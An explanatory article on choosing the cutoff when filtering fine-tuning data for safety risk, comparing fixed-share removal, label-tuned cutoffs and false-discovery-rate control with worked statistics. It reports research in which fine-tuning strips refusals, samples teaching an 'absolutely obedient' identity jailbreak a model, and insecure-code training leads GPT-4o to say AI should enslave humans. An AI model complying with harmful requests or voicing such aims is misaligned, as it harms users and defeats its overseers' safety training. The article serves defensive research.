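# How to set the cutoff when filtering fine-tuning data for safety risk

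## What a cutoff on a risk score decides

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general chat model on medical questions, and a software company might fine-tune one on its own code. Each training example, or sample, usually consists of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that response more probable. Some developers fine-tune models for their own use. Others sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads the samples and the provider trains and hosts the model.

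Chat models normally go through safety training before release, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo some of this training, so developers often screen the fine-tuning data first. They give each sample a risk score, which is higher when the sample seems more likely to make the trained model unsafe, and remove every sample that scores above a cutoff. Once the scores have ranked the samples, the cutoff determines how many harmless ones the developer discards and how many dangerous ones remain.

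### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on as few as ten samples that paired a harmful instruction with a harmful answer. They then tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The share of instructions that the model answered harmfully, called the attack success rate, rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama. The training run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The harmful samples made up the whole training set in these experiments, so the results don't show what ten of them would do among thousands of harmless ones.

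Fine-tuning on ordinary data also did damage, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used public set of everyday instructions with answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar set, raised both rates somewhat less.

Samples within a dataset also differ in how much damage they do. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to remove openly harmful entries from Alpaca, then picked the 100 remaining samples that most resembled known harmful samples in the model's internal representation. Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 71% of harmful requests after training on those 100, compared with 13% after training on 100 random samples and about 66% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Many of the samples their methods selected were lists, bullet points or math. The main argument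 for scoring samples one by one is that if a small part of the data does much of the damage, removing that part is an attractive remedy.

Newer models show the same weakness, but only with some datasets. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on benign data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all of those 84 were trained on general instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly changed refusal rates by no more than a few points. Chance also affected the results, since runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26.

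Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated a benign dataset of 1,000 samples into eight more languages and trained six small models on the versions. One model, trained and tested in Portuguese, complied with four times as many harmful prompts as it had before training. Another became less compliant in almost every language, possibly because training had degraded it overall. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take audio as input, where attacks succeeded up to 87% of the time after training on selected benign recordings.

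### Harm in content and harm in effect

"Risky sample" can mean two things. Some samples have visibly harmful content, such as a response that explains how to rob a bank. Others look harmless and cause harm only through their effect on the trained model.

A response's risk score may not show how training on that response will affect a model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the response contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a selection of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Training on the same code did not produce similar behaviour when the prompts openly asked for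 insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes. A filter that scored only the responses would have given both versions the same scores.

Replications have been mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and another that measured it at well under 1%. In the second, the rate for the teaching version was still significantly above the untrained baseline. Context seems to affect the size of the effect more than whether it occurs.

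*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a more extreme case. A misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers deleted every sequence that contained a number with negative associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Even careful reading would not find the risky samples in such a dataset.

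Some examples have alarming content but make the model safer, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these into 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo after training fell from 91.8% to 23%. A filter that checked only prompts would remove these refusal examples.

A developer can define a risky sample by its content or by its effect on the model, and the choice changes how many risky samples there are to find and how anyone could check. People can label content by reading it, even if they sometimes disagree. Effect shows only after training, and researchers usually measure it on groups of 100 or 1,000 samples because the influence of a single sample is too small to see. Effect also depends on the model. The results of Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a sample that is risky for one model may be harmless for a similar one.

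### Three kinds of risk score

A content classifier is a model that scores how harmful a text is. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free one that gives a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. Microsoft screens the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, and the training job fails if harmful content exceeds a set severity level. Classifiers differ widely even on plainly harmful text. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested four tools on 100 plainly harmful answers. OpenAI's tool at the time flagged 21, two others flagged 17 and 27, and GPT-4 with a grading prompt flagged all 100. None of the four flagged any of ten other samples that trained a model to adopt an "absolutely obedient" identity, yet fine-tuning on those ten raised the attack success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%.

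The second kind of score uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, took a set of harmful prompts, each with one response that complies and one that refuses. They averaged the activations over the complying responses and subtracted the average over the refusals. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that represents compliance, and a training sample scores high when its activations shift far along it. They chose compliance because, in their experiments and those of Cao and colleagues, models that had lost refusals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally but complied more.

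Samples with high scores of this kind tend to be damaging. Li, Li and colleagues scored each Alpaca sample by its similarity to unsafe responses minus its similarity to refusals (*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, 2025). Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring samples gave an attack success rate of 39% on one benchmark, compared with 18.5% for random samples. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied a related projection to character traits such as sycophancy, and the projection flagged some samples that a language model judge had passed.

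Gradient alignment, the third kind, is the most direct attempt to predict effect. The gradient of a sample, g(z), describes how the model's error on that sample changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters against it. Suppose the model takes one training step on sample z, with step size η. To a first approximation, its error on some unsafe response u then falls by

η · ⟨g(z), g(u)⟩,

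where the angle brackets denote the inner product, a number that is large when the two gradients point the same way. A positive value means that training on z makes the unsafe response more probable. He and colleagues compared each sample with the average gradient of several unsafe responses, and subtracted the same quantity for refusals:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

Without the subtraction, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca samples produced a higher attack success rate (53.1%) than fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring ones (46.6%). With the subtraction, the rate was 3.8% for the lowest-scoring samples and 66.5% for the highest-scoring ones.

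None of these scores is a probability. A gradient score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance of harm, and it has no fixed relation to a classifier score of 0.4. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) say they use their gradient score only to rank samples and do not need calibrated estimates. A ranking is enough to decide which samples to remove first, but it does not determine how many to remove.

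### The mistakes at a given cutoff

A filter can flag a benign sample, which is a false flag, or keep a risky one, which is a miss. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are risky, and the false discovery proportion is the share that are benign, so the two add up to 1. Power, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of all risky samples that the filter flags.

An invented example shows how they behave. A developer has 10,000 samples, of which 200 are risky and 9,800 are benign. The scores of the benign samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of the risky samples follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The example assumes that the status of every sample is settled, which is rarely true in practice.

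A cutoff of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean for benign samples. In a normal distribution, 2.275% of samples lie above that point, so the filter wrongly flags 9,800 × 0.02275 ≈ 223 benign samples. The same cutoff is one standard deviation below the mean for risky samples, and 84.13% of the distribution lies above it, so the filter catches 200 × 0.8413 ≈ 168 risky samples and misses 32. It flags 391 samples in all. Power is 84%, but precision is only 168/391, or 43%, so more than half of the samples the developer removes are harmless.

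The cause is the rarity of risk. There are 49 benign samples for every risky one, so even a small error rate among the benign samples yields more flags than a high success rate among the risky ones. If π is the share of risky samples in the data and f the share of benign samples that the filter flags, then

precision = π · power / (π · power + (1 − π) · f).

If 2,000 of the 10,000 samples were risky, the same score and cutoff would give a precision of 90%, but if only 20 were risky, precision would be about 7%. So when a developer tests a filter on a set that is half risky and half benign, a much smaller share of its flags will be false than on real data.

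Moving the cutoff exchanges one kind of mistake for the other:

| Cutoff | False flags | Risky samples flagged | Misses | Precision | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 655 | 187 | 13 | 22% | 93% |
| 2.0 | 223 | 168 | 32 | 43% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 61 | 138 | 62 | 69% | 69% |
| 3.0 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 88% | 50% |

### Why a good AUROC does not supply a cutoff

Researchers often report the quality of a score as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen risky sample scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the difference between a risky and a benign score is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is about 0.983. This is close to perfect, but it is the same for every row of the table, including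 the one in which 78% of the flags are false.

AUROC is not enough to set a cutoff, because it doesn't account for how rare risky samples are or what values the scores take. It is the probability that a randomly chosen risky sample scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to every score in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.983, but a cutoff of 2 would then flag almost the entire dataset.

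Cao and colleagues found something similar. They fitted a simple classifier to the activations of each original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged after fine-tuning. On activations from the last position before the model's answer, its AUROC was at least 0.981 in every fine-tuned model. Yet with the cutoff from the original model, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened, and flagged no harmless requests. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores while largely preserving their order. The classifier scored requests, but the same lesson applies to scoring training samples.

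The example also assumes better separation than Reddy and colleagues found when they tested their gradient score on 6,000 insecure code samples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The AUROC was 0.865 for one model and 0.604 for another. If both groups had normal scores with standard deviation 1, an AUROC of 0.865 would put their means about 1.56 apart, instead of 3 as in the example. A cutoff of 2 would still produce 223 false flags, but it would catch only about 66 of the 200 risky samples, for a precision of 23%.

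A cutoff also assumes that risk rises with the score across the whole range, which can be false. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked samples by several existing scores, took five groups of 1,000 from the top to the bottom of each ranking, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on samples from the Dolly dataset ranked by the gradient score of He and colleagues, the attack success rate was 3.5% for the top group and 38.7% for the middle group. A cutoff that removed only the top group would have discarded the least damaging samples and kept the most damaging. The gradient score ordered the groups correctly in one of six combinations of model and dataset, and the new score that Wang and colleagues propose did so in 10 of 12. Wang and colleagues have an interest in their own score doing better, and some of the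 misordering may be chance, given how much results varied between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments. However, the 35-point reversal is larger than any gap between seeds that Cao and colleagues reported.

These difficulties have led to four views on where to put the cutoff and whether to have one. The first is to remove a fixed share of the highest-scoring samples, retrain, and test the resulting model to see whether the share was right. The second, borrowed from statistics, is to set the cutoff so that the expected share of flags that are false stays below a chosen limit. The third is to estimate the probability that each sample is risky, and remove the sample when the expected harm of keeping it exceeds the value lost by removing it. The fourth is that scores for single samples are too weak or too easy to evade to be the basis for the decision, and that developers should rely on other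 safeguards.

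## Remove a fixed share and test by retraining

Researchers who build filters for fine-tuning data usually decide beforehand what share of the data to remove, most often 20%, rather than choosing a cutoff score directly. In a dataset of 10,000 samples, removing 20% sets the cutoff at the score that separates the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the rest. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the remaining samples and measure its attack success rate. If the rate is too high, they can change the share and train again.

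Removing a fixed share requires only a ranking, which is all that most risk scores provide. A shift in the scores like the one that undermined the fixed cutoff of Cao and colleagues would leave mostly the same samples in the top 20%. The method also requires no labelled samples and no assumption about how benign and risky scores are distributed. The developer knows how much data the filter will discard before scoring any of it.

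Retraining is the more important half of the method. Unlike a label on a single sample, the trained model's attack success rate depends on the particular model and the whole dataset. A developer who has retrained and tested therefore does not need to decide whether each removed sample was risky. However, the test covers only what the developer thought to include. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and those models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions of a kind that a benchmark of harmful requests does not contain.

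### DataShield on 10,000 samples

Zhang and colleagues' filter, DataShield, ranks samples by their shift along the compliance direction, which is the average difference in activations between complying and refusing responses. It computes this direction at every layer of the model from 100 harmful prompts, then picks the layer that best separates the two kinds of response. It measures separation by dividing the variation between the two groups along the direction by the total variation along it, so a value near 1 means the groups hardly overlap. The best layer was the 14th in two Llama models and the 19th in Qwen2.5.

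The score of a training sample with prompt x and response y is then

score(x, y) = (h(y) − h(x)) · v,

where v is the compliance direction at the chosen layer, scaled to length 1, h(y) is the average activation over the response, and h(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt. Ideally the second term would come from the answer that the model itself would have given, so that the score measured the change that training asks for. Generating an answer for every sample is slow, so the last prompt token stands in for it.

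To justify the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues compared the average scores of seven datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were, and found a correlation above 0.9. This is weak evidence that the score can rank two ordinary Alpaca samples correctly, because the comparison used dataset averages and the responses included stock refusals and eager acceptances.

They tested the filter on 10,000 samples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly, removing the top 2,000 each time and training on the other 8,000. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of direct harmful requests:

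| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 samples | Top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 47% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 60% |

(The table omits Qwen2.5 with Dolly. The published figures for that model without filtering match, on all three benchmarks, those of a different filter on Llama 3, which looks like a copying error.)

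Filtering helped in every row, and by more than a smaller training set would explain. GradSafe, an older gradient-based score, removed just as many Alpaca samples but left Llama 3.1 at 58.25%. However, the benefit of removing 20% varied widely. For Llama 3, it reversed 86% of the increase caused by Alpaca but only 29% of the increase caused by Dolly. Zhang and colleagues note that filtering at a fixed ratio can leave a model much less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

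One likely reason is that the damaging samples in Dolly extend well below the top 20%. Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly using Li and colleagues' score and trained Qwen3-8B on separate groups of 1,000 samples. The attack success rate was 84% after training on the highest-scoring group and 71% after training on the next. A filter that removed only the top 20% would leave most of that second group in the data.

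### SafeTulu on 939,343 samples

Reddy and colleagues removed the same share of a much larger dataset, Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning samples, and called the filtered version SafeTulu. They scored each sample with a form of gradient alignment that compares it with 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset.

Gradients have as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every sample is impractical. Reddy and colleagues made three savings:

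- They computed gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and only in its last four blocks of layers.
- They multiplied each layer's gradient by fixed random matrices, which shrinks it to a 32 × 32 table while roughly preserving inner products.
- They approximated each table by the product of one column a and one row b, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

The similarity of two samples is then the sum, over layers ℓ, of

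(a_ℓ · a′_ℓ) × (b_ℓ · b′_ℓ),

which equals the inner product of the two compressed gradients. They grouped the unsafe responses into clusters, scored each training sample by its average similarity to the members of the nearest cluster, and removed the top 20%. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

They fine-tuned four models on the filtered data, with three random seeds each, and attacked them with GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to each harmful request. Attack success fell from 47.7% with all the data to 37.0% for Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo 2 1B, and from 11.7% to 7.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates come from GCG attacks, so they are not comparable with those for DataShield. Scores on tests of general ability mostly did not fall. A second attack, which leads the model toward the harmful request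 over several turns, succeeded 3 to 7 percentage points less often.

Reddy and colleagues also tested removing a random 20%, a control missing from the DataShield comparison. Random removal raised attack success on Qwen to 52.0%, so the filter's gain there came from the ranking. On the 8B model, random removal lowered the rate by 2 points to 9.7%, compared with a 4.7-point drop from the filter. They don't report attack success for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the damage the filter prevented.

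The small model's scores also helped larger models from other families. Similarly, Wang and colleagues used their own score to rank the groups on Qwen3-8B, and the order still held when they trained the 14B and 32B versions. Scoring therefore takes less and less compute, and training runs account for most of the compute this approach uses.

### Where the 20% came from

The figure comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*. They gave every training sample a weight and adjusted the weights until a model trained on the weighted data also did well on a separate set of safe examples. They then removed the samples with the lowest weights. They built their main test dataset from 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations, so about a fifth of it was suspect, and they removed a fifth. They removed only 10% of another dataset that they considered benign.

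Li and colleagues then removed 2,000 of 10,000 samples, "following SEAL", but their datasets consisted of programming, medical and mathematical examples, and nobody had deliberately added unsafe conversations to make up a fifth of the data. Zhang and colleagues cite both papers for the 20% ratio.

Li and colleagues' results show that a fixed share may not suit every dataset. On the programming set, their filter left Llama 3 with an attack success rate of 22%, compared with 28% after random removal. On the mathematical set, the filter's attack success rates were within one percentage point of those after random removal for all three models they tested. The filter removed 2,000 samples from that set, although it probably contained little worth removing. Cao and colleagues had also found that training on school mathematics rarely weakened refusals.

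### A share that does not respond to the data

In the invented dataset of 10,000 samples, 200 of which are risky, removing the top 20% puts the cutoff at about 0.90. The filter catches 196 of the risky samples but also discards 1,804 benign ones, so 90% of its flags are false. Compared with a cutoff of 2, it discards about 56 more benign samples for each additional risky one it catches.

Losing 1,804 benign samples may be acceptable if ten more risky samples can undo a model's safety training and the developer has data to spare. Removing a large share also partly protects against a weak score. At the AUROC of 0.865 that Reddy and colleagues reported for one model, removing the top 20% would still catch about 150 of the 200 risky samples, compared with 66 at a cutoff of 2.

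The trouble is that the filter removes 2,000 samples whatever the dataset contains. The next table keeps the score distributions of the example and changes only the number of risky samples:

| Risky samples in the data | Cutoff | Risky removed | Benign removed | Risky left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 196 | 1,804 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 1.86 | 1,747 | 253 | 253 |
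| 4,000 | 3.00 | 1,992 | 8 | 2,008 |

If the dataset has no risky samples, every removal is a mistake. If it has 4,000, the filter leaves half of them in the training data, and even a perfect score couldn't do better because the filter removes only 2,000 samples. The rule works well only when the share removed is close to the risky share, as it was in the dataset of Shen and colleagues. A provider that screens uploads from many customers can't expect that, because some customers will send clean data and a few will send mostly harmful data.

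### Trying several shares

Defenders of the practice can reply that nothing obliges a developer to stay at 20%. The ranking stays the same for every share, so it is possible to train on several versions of the data and keep the one that gives the best model. Reddy and colleagues did this for Llama 3.2 1B, using their gradient score and also a language model that rated each sample's content for safety. The table gives GCG attack success rates, averaged over three seeds:

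| Share removed | Gradient score | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

The best share to remove depends on the score. The judge did best at 10%, and at 20% it was no better than no filter. The gradient score did best at 20%, which is the share Reddy and colleagues used to compare the two in their main experiment, so the comparison favored the gradient score. On this model, the gap between them was 8.7 points at 20% and 4.7 points when each had its own best share.

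Attack success also rose again when the filters removed too much data. It should have levelled off if they were discarding only harmless samples, so the rise suggests that they had begun to remove samples that protect the model. Tulu 3 contains such samples, including refusals of harmful requests. Even when set to remove 20% of the data, the gradient filter discarded about 40% of each of two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, including at least some plain refusals. A developer who did not retrain the model would have had no sign that filtering was bringing the risk back.

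Differences between neighbouring shares are harder to trust. The standard errors are mostly between 1 and 2.5 points, so the drop from 38.0% to 35.0% with the gradient score could be chance, but the rise from 30.3% to 39.0% is much too large for that. The sweep therefore supports the claim that 40% is too much for this model and score, and it narrows the best share only to somewhere between 10% and 40%. It covered one of the four models. Reddy and colleagues also used 20% for the others, but how well a good share for one model works for another is an open question.

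Shen and colleagues got a different result when they varied the share of data kept. They had GPT-4 compare answers from their filtered models with answers from a model trained on all the data. On safety questions, the filtered models did well whether they had kept 20% of the data or 80%. But at 20%, random selection did just as well, raising the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the filtered model by 15.2 points, compared with about 14.5 for their ranking. At 80%, random selection gained 5 points and their ranking gained between 15 and 20. A model trained on much less data has less opportunity to lose its refusals, whichever samples it sees. Unless a sweep includes a random control at each share, researchers can mistake the benefit of shorter training for a benefit of the ranking.

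This testing takes a lot of computing. Shen and colleagues needed 16 hours to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on their full dataset and 13 hours on 80% of it. If time grows in proportion to the data, training once at each of the five shares in the table would take about 68 hours, and three seeds would take just over 200. Random controls would nearly double that. The expense hardly matters for the ten-sample datasets of Qi and colleagues, where a run cost less than 20 cents. But a full sweep for every dataset is unrealistic for a provider with thousands of customers, or for a developer with a million samples and a large model.

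The developer also needs two sets of test prompts, one for choosing the share to remove and one for estimating the attack success rate at that share. The share with the lowest rate on the first set may have done well partly by chance, so that rate will tend to be too low. The second set gives a fairer estimate because it wasn't used to make the choice.

### Tuning the cutoff on 100 labels

An easier way to adapt the cutoff is to label a few samples and see which value best separates the harmful ones from the benign ones. Choi, Du and Li (2024) did this for SAFT, an early filter they described in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They collected the model's activations for all the fine-tuning samples, subtracted the average, and found the single direction along which the samples varied most. They assumed that harmful samples lie further from the centre than benign ones, so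 they scored each sample by its squared distance from the centre along that direction. Versions that used several directions separated the samples less well. To set the cutoff, they took 100 labelled samples and tried 100 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest score.

Choi and colleagues tested SAFT on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which between 10% and 30% were harmful. At 30%, the filter had an AUROC of 0.69, a precision of 54% and a power (the share of harmful samples it caught) of 59%. That works out at about 980 removed samples, 530 harmful and 450 benign, with 370 harmful ones left in. The share of harmful answers from Llama 2 fell from 40.9% to 29.6%, compared with 37.5% after random removal of the same number of samples. They reduced the share to 26.3% by lowering the cutoff until the filter removed more than half the data.

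Unlike a fixed share, a cutoff on the score lets the number of removals grow and shrink with the data. The weak point is the number of labels. At 30% contamination, 100 labelled samples include about 30 harmful ones. If the true power is 59%, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of

√(0.59 × 0.41 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

so the measured value could easily fall anywhere between 41% and 77%. The estimate of precision rests on about 33 flagged samples and is about as rough. Choosing the best of 100 candidate cutoffs on the same few labels adds a further error, because the winner is partly the one that happened to suit those samples.

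This gets much worse when risky samples are rarer. In the invented dataset, where 2% of samples are risky, 100 randomly chosen samples contain two risky ones on average, and 13% of the time they contain none. Suppose they contain exactly two, and the developer sets the cutoff just low enough to catch both. In nine draws out of ten, that cutoff will fall between 1.05 and 3.76. A cutoff of 1.05 discards about 1,440 benign samples, while a cutoff of 3.76 discards about one but misses 155 of the 200 risky samples. The developer would have to label about 1,500 samples to get 30 risky ones, the number Choi and colleagues had at their highest contamination.

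## Limit the share of flags that are wrong

A developer can first decide what share of flags may be false, say 10%, and then use a statistical rule to calculate the cutoff from the scores. Developers who instead remove a fixed share of the data, or tune a cutoff on a few labels, choose the cutoff first and learn only afterwards, if at all, how many flags were false.

The rule limits the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average of the false discovery proportion over many repeated filtering runs, counting a run with no flags as zero. Geneticists commonly control the FDR when they search thousands of genes for a few worth studying. AI researchers have begun to control it too. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so to limit false findings when searching a generative model for patterns of behaviour. Using FDR control to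 remove risky fine-tuning samples is still a proposal, and the closest tests address a different question about training data.

### One test for each sample

The method treats filtering 10,000 samples as 10,000 hypothesis tests, each with the null hypothesis that the sample is benign. A sample's p-value is the probability that a benign sample would score at least as high as it did, and the filter flags the sample if this probability is low enough. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines p-values as valid if a benign sample has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less, at most a 1% chance of 0.01 or less, and so on for every value between 0 and 1.

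The invented dataset specifies the distribution of benign scores, so its p-values are exact. A score of 2, for instance, has a p-value of 0.023. In practice, developers don't know this distribution and have to estimate p-values from samples they know to be benign.

The simplest rule flags every sample with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which here means a score above 1.645. It catches 182 of the 200 risky samples. But 5% of the 9,800 benign samples also score that high, so about 490 of its flags, or 73%, are wrong.

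*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) describes the same problem in drug discovery. Only 3% of the molecules in its dataset were active against an HIV target. About 80% of the molecules that a calibrated model labelled active with 90% confidence were inactive. At 99% confidence, more than 35% were still inactive. The confidence level was correct on average over all molecules, but not among those labelled active.

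At the other extreme, the Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. It divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a sample needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less to be flagged, which means a score above 4.42. The filter then catches only about 16 of the 200 risky samples. Choosing a different cutoff with the same protection would barely help. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that when the tests are nearly independent, the loosest such cutoff is almost the same as Bonferroni's.

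### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a rule that falls between these extremes. For m samples and a chosen rate q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position k with the line k × q / m.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its line.
4. Flag the sample in that position and all samples before it. If no p-value is at or below its line, flag nothing.

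Here is the procedure on ten p-values, with q set to 10%:

| Position | p-value | Line | At or below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no |

The last "yes" is in position 5, so the procedure flags the first five samples. That includes the third, although its p-value is above its own line. Bonferroni at the same 10% would flag only the first two.

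The third sample makes sense if the lines are read as estimates of the share of false flags. With a cutoff at a p-value of 0.05, at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 benign samples should fall below it by chance. Five samples fall below it, so the estimated share is 0.5/5, or 10%. Stopping at the third sample would give 0.34/3, or 11%, and going on to the sixth would give 0.7/6, or 12%. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes the procedure as choosing the loosest cutoff at which the estimated share stays within q.

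### Why the limit holds

The true FDR stays below q when the p-values are independent, even though the estimate can be wrong. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof.

If we set one benign sample's p-value to 0 and run the procedure, it flags r samples, including this one. Because the sample's real p-value wasn't used, r depends only on the other samples. When we restore the real p-value, the procedure flags the same r samples if that p-value is at most r × q / m. Otherwise, it does not flag this sample.

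A benign sample's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of a false flag here is r × q / m. When it happens, this sample makes up 1/r of all the flags. Its expected contribution to the false discovery proportion is therefore

(r × q / m) × (1/r) = q / m.

The r cancels, so the contribution is the same whatever the other samples look like. Adding it up over all the benign samples gives

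FDR = q × (number of benign samples / m).

In the invented dataset, 98% of the samples are benign, so the FDR is 9.8% when q is 10%. The FDR is an average, so the share of false flags in a single run could easily be 7% or 13%.

### The cutoff on 10,000 samples

With a 10% limit on the share of wrong flags, the procedure sets the cutoff near 3.08 on the invented dataset. This cutoff flags about 104 samples, of which about 94 are risky and 10 benign, and it misses the other 106 risky samples.

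Unlike a fixed share, the cutoff responds to the number of risky samples in the data:

| Risky samples in the data | Cutoff | Risky removed | Benign removed | Risky left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | usually flags nothing | 0 | usually 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 3.08 | 94 | 10 | 106 |
| 2,000 | 2.10 | 1,630 | 142 | 370 |
| 4,000 | 1.78 | 3,558 | 227 | 442 |

In a dataset with no risky samples, every flag is false, so an FDR of 10% means that the procedure flags anything in only one run out of ten. A provider that screens uploads from many customers would therefore leave nine out of ten clean datasets untouched. Removing the top 20% would take 2,000 samples from every clean dataset of 10,000.

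The procedure is stricter than it needs to be when many samples are risky. In the last row, 6% of the flags are false, although the developer allowed 10%, because only 60% of the samples are benign. The statistician John Storey proposed a correction that estimates the benign share from the large p-values. Benign p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while risky ones cluster near 0, so nearly all the p-values above some value λ, such as 0.5, belong to benign samples. In the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) use in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, the estimate is

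benign share ≈ (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

The developer then runs the procedure at q divided by this estimate. With 4,000 risky samples, about 3,005 p-values exceed 0.5 and the estimate is 3,006/5,000, or 60%, so the procedure runs at 16.6% instead of 10%. This change catches about 180 more risky samples, wrongly flags about 190 more benign ones, and raises the FDR to the intended 10%. With 200 risky samples, the estimate is 98%, and the correction catches less than one more risky sample on average.

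*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a refinement of this correction for identifying which texts a model was trained on. The null hypothesis was that the model was not trained on the text. Storey's estimate of the null share tends to be too high, because some p-values above λ belong to texts the model was trained on, so the refinement estimates the share from the p-values closest to 1. In one test, this raised the share of training texts found from 52% to 86%. However, the allowed error rate in that test was 50%, and a developer filtering data may want a much lower one.

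### Near-duplicate samples

The proof assumes that the p-values are independent. But fine-tuning datasets can contain many near-duplicates, such as one instruction repeated with different names, and their scores are correlated.

The limit still holds if the p-values are positively dependent, which roughly means that a larger p-value for one benign sample never makes large p-values for the others less likely. Bates and colleagues proved that p-values have this property when they come from comparing every sample with the same set of known benign samples. But the proof requires the benign samples in the data to be independent of each other, so it doesn't cover data with near-duplicates.

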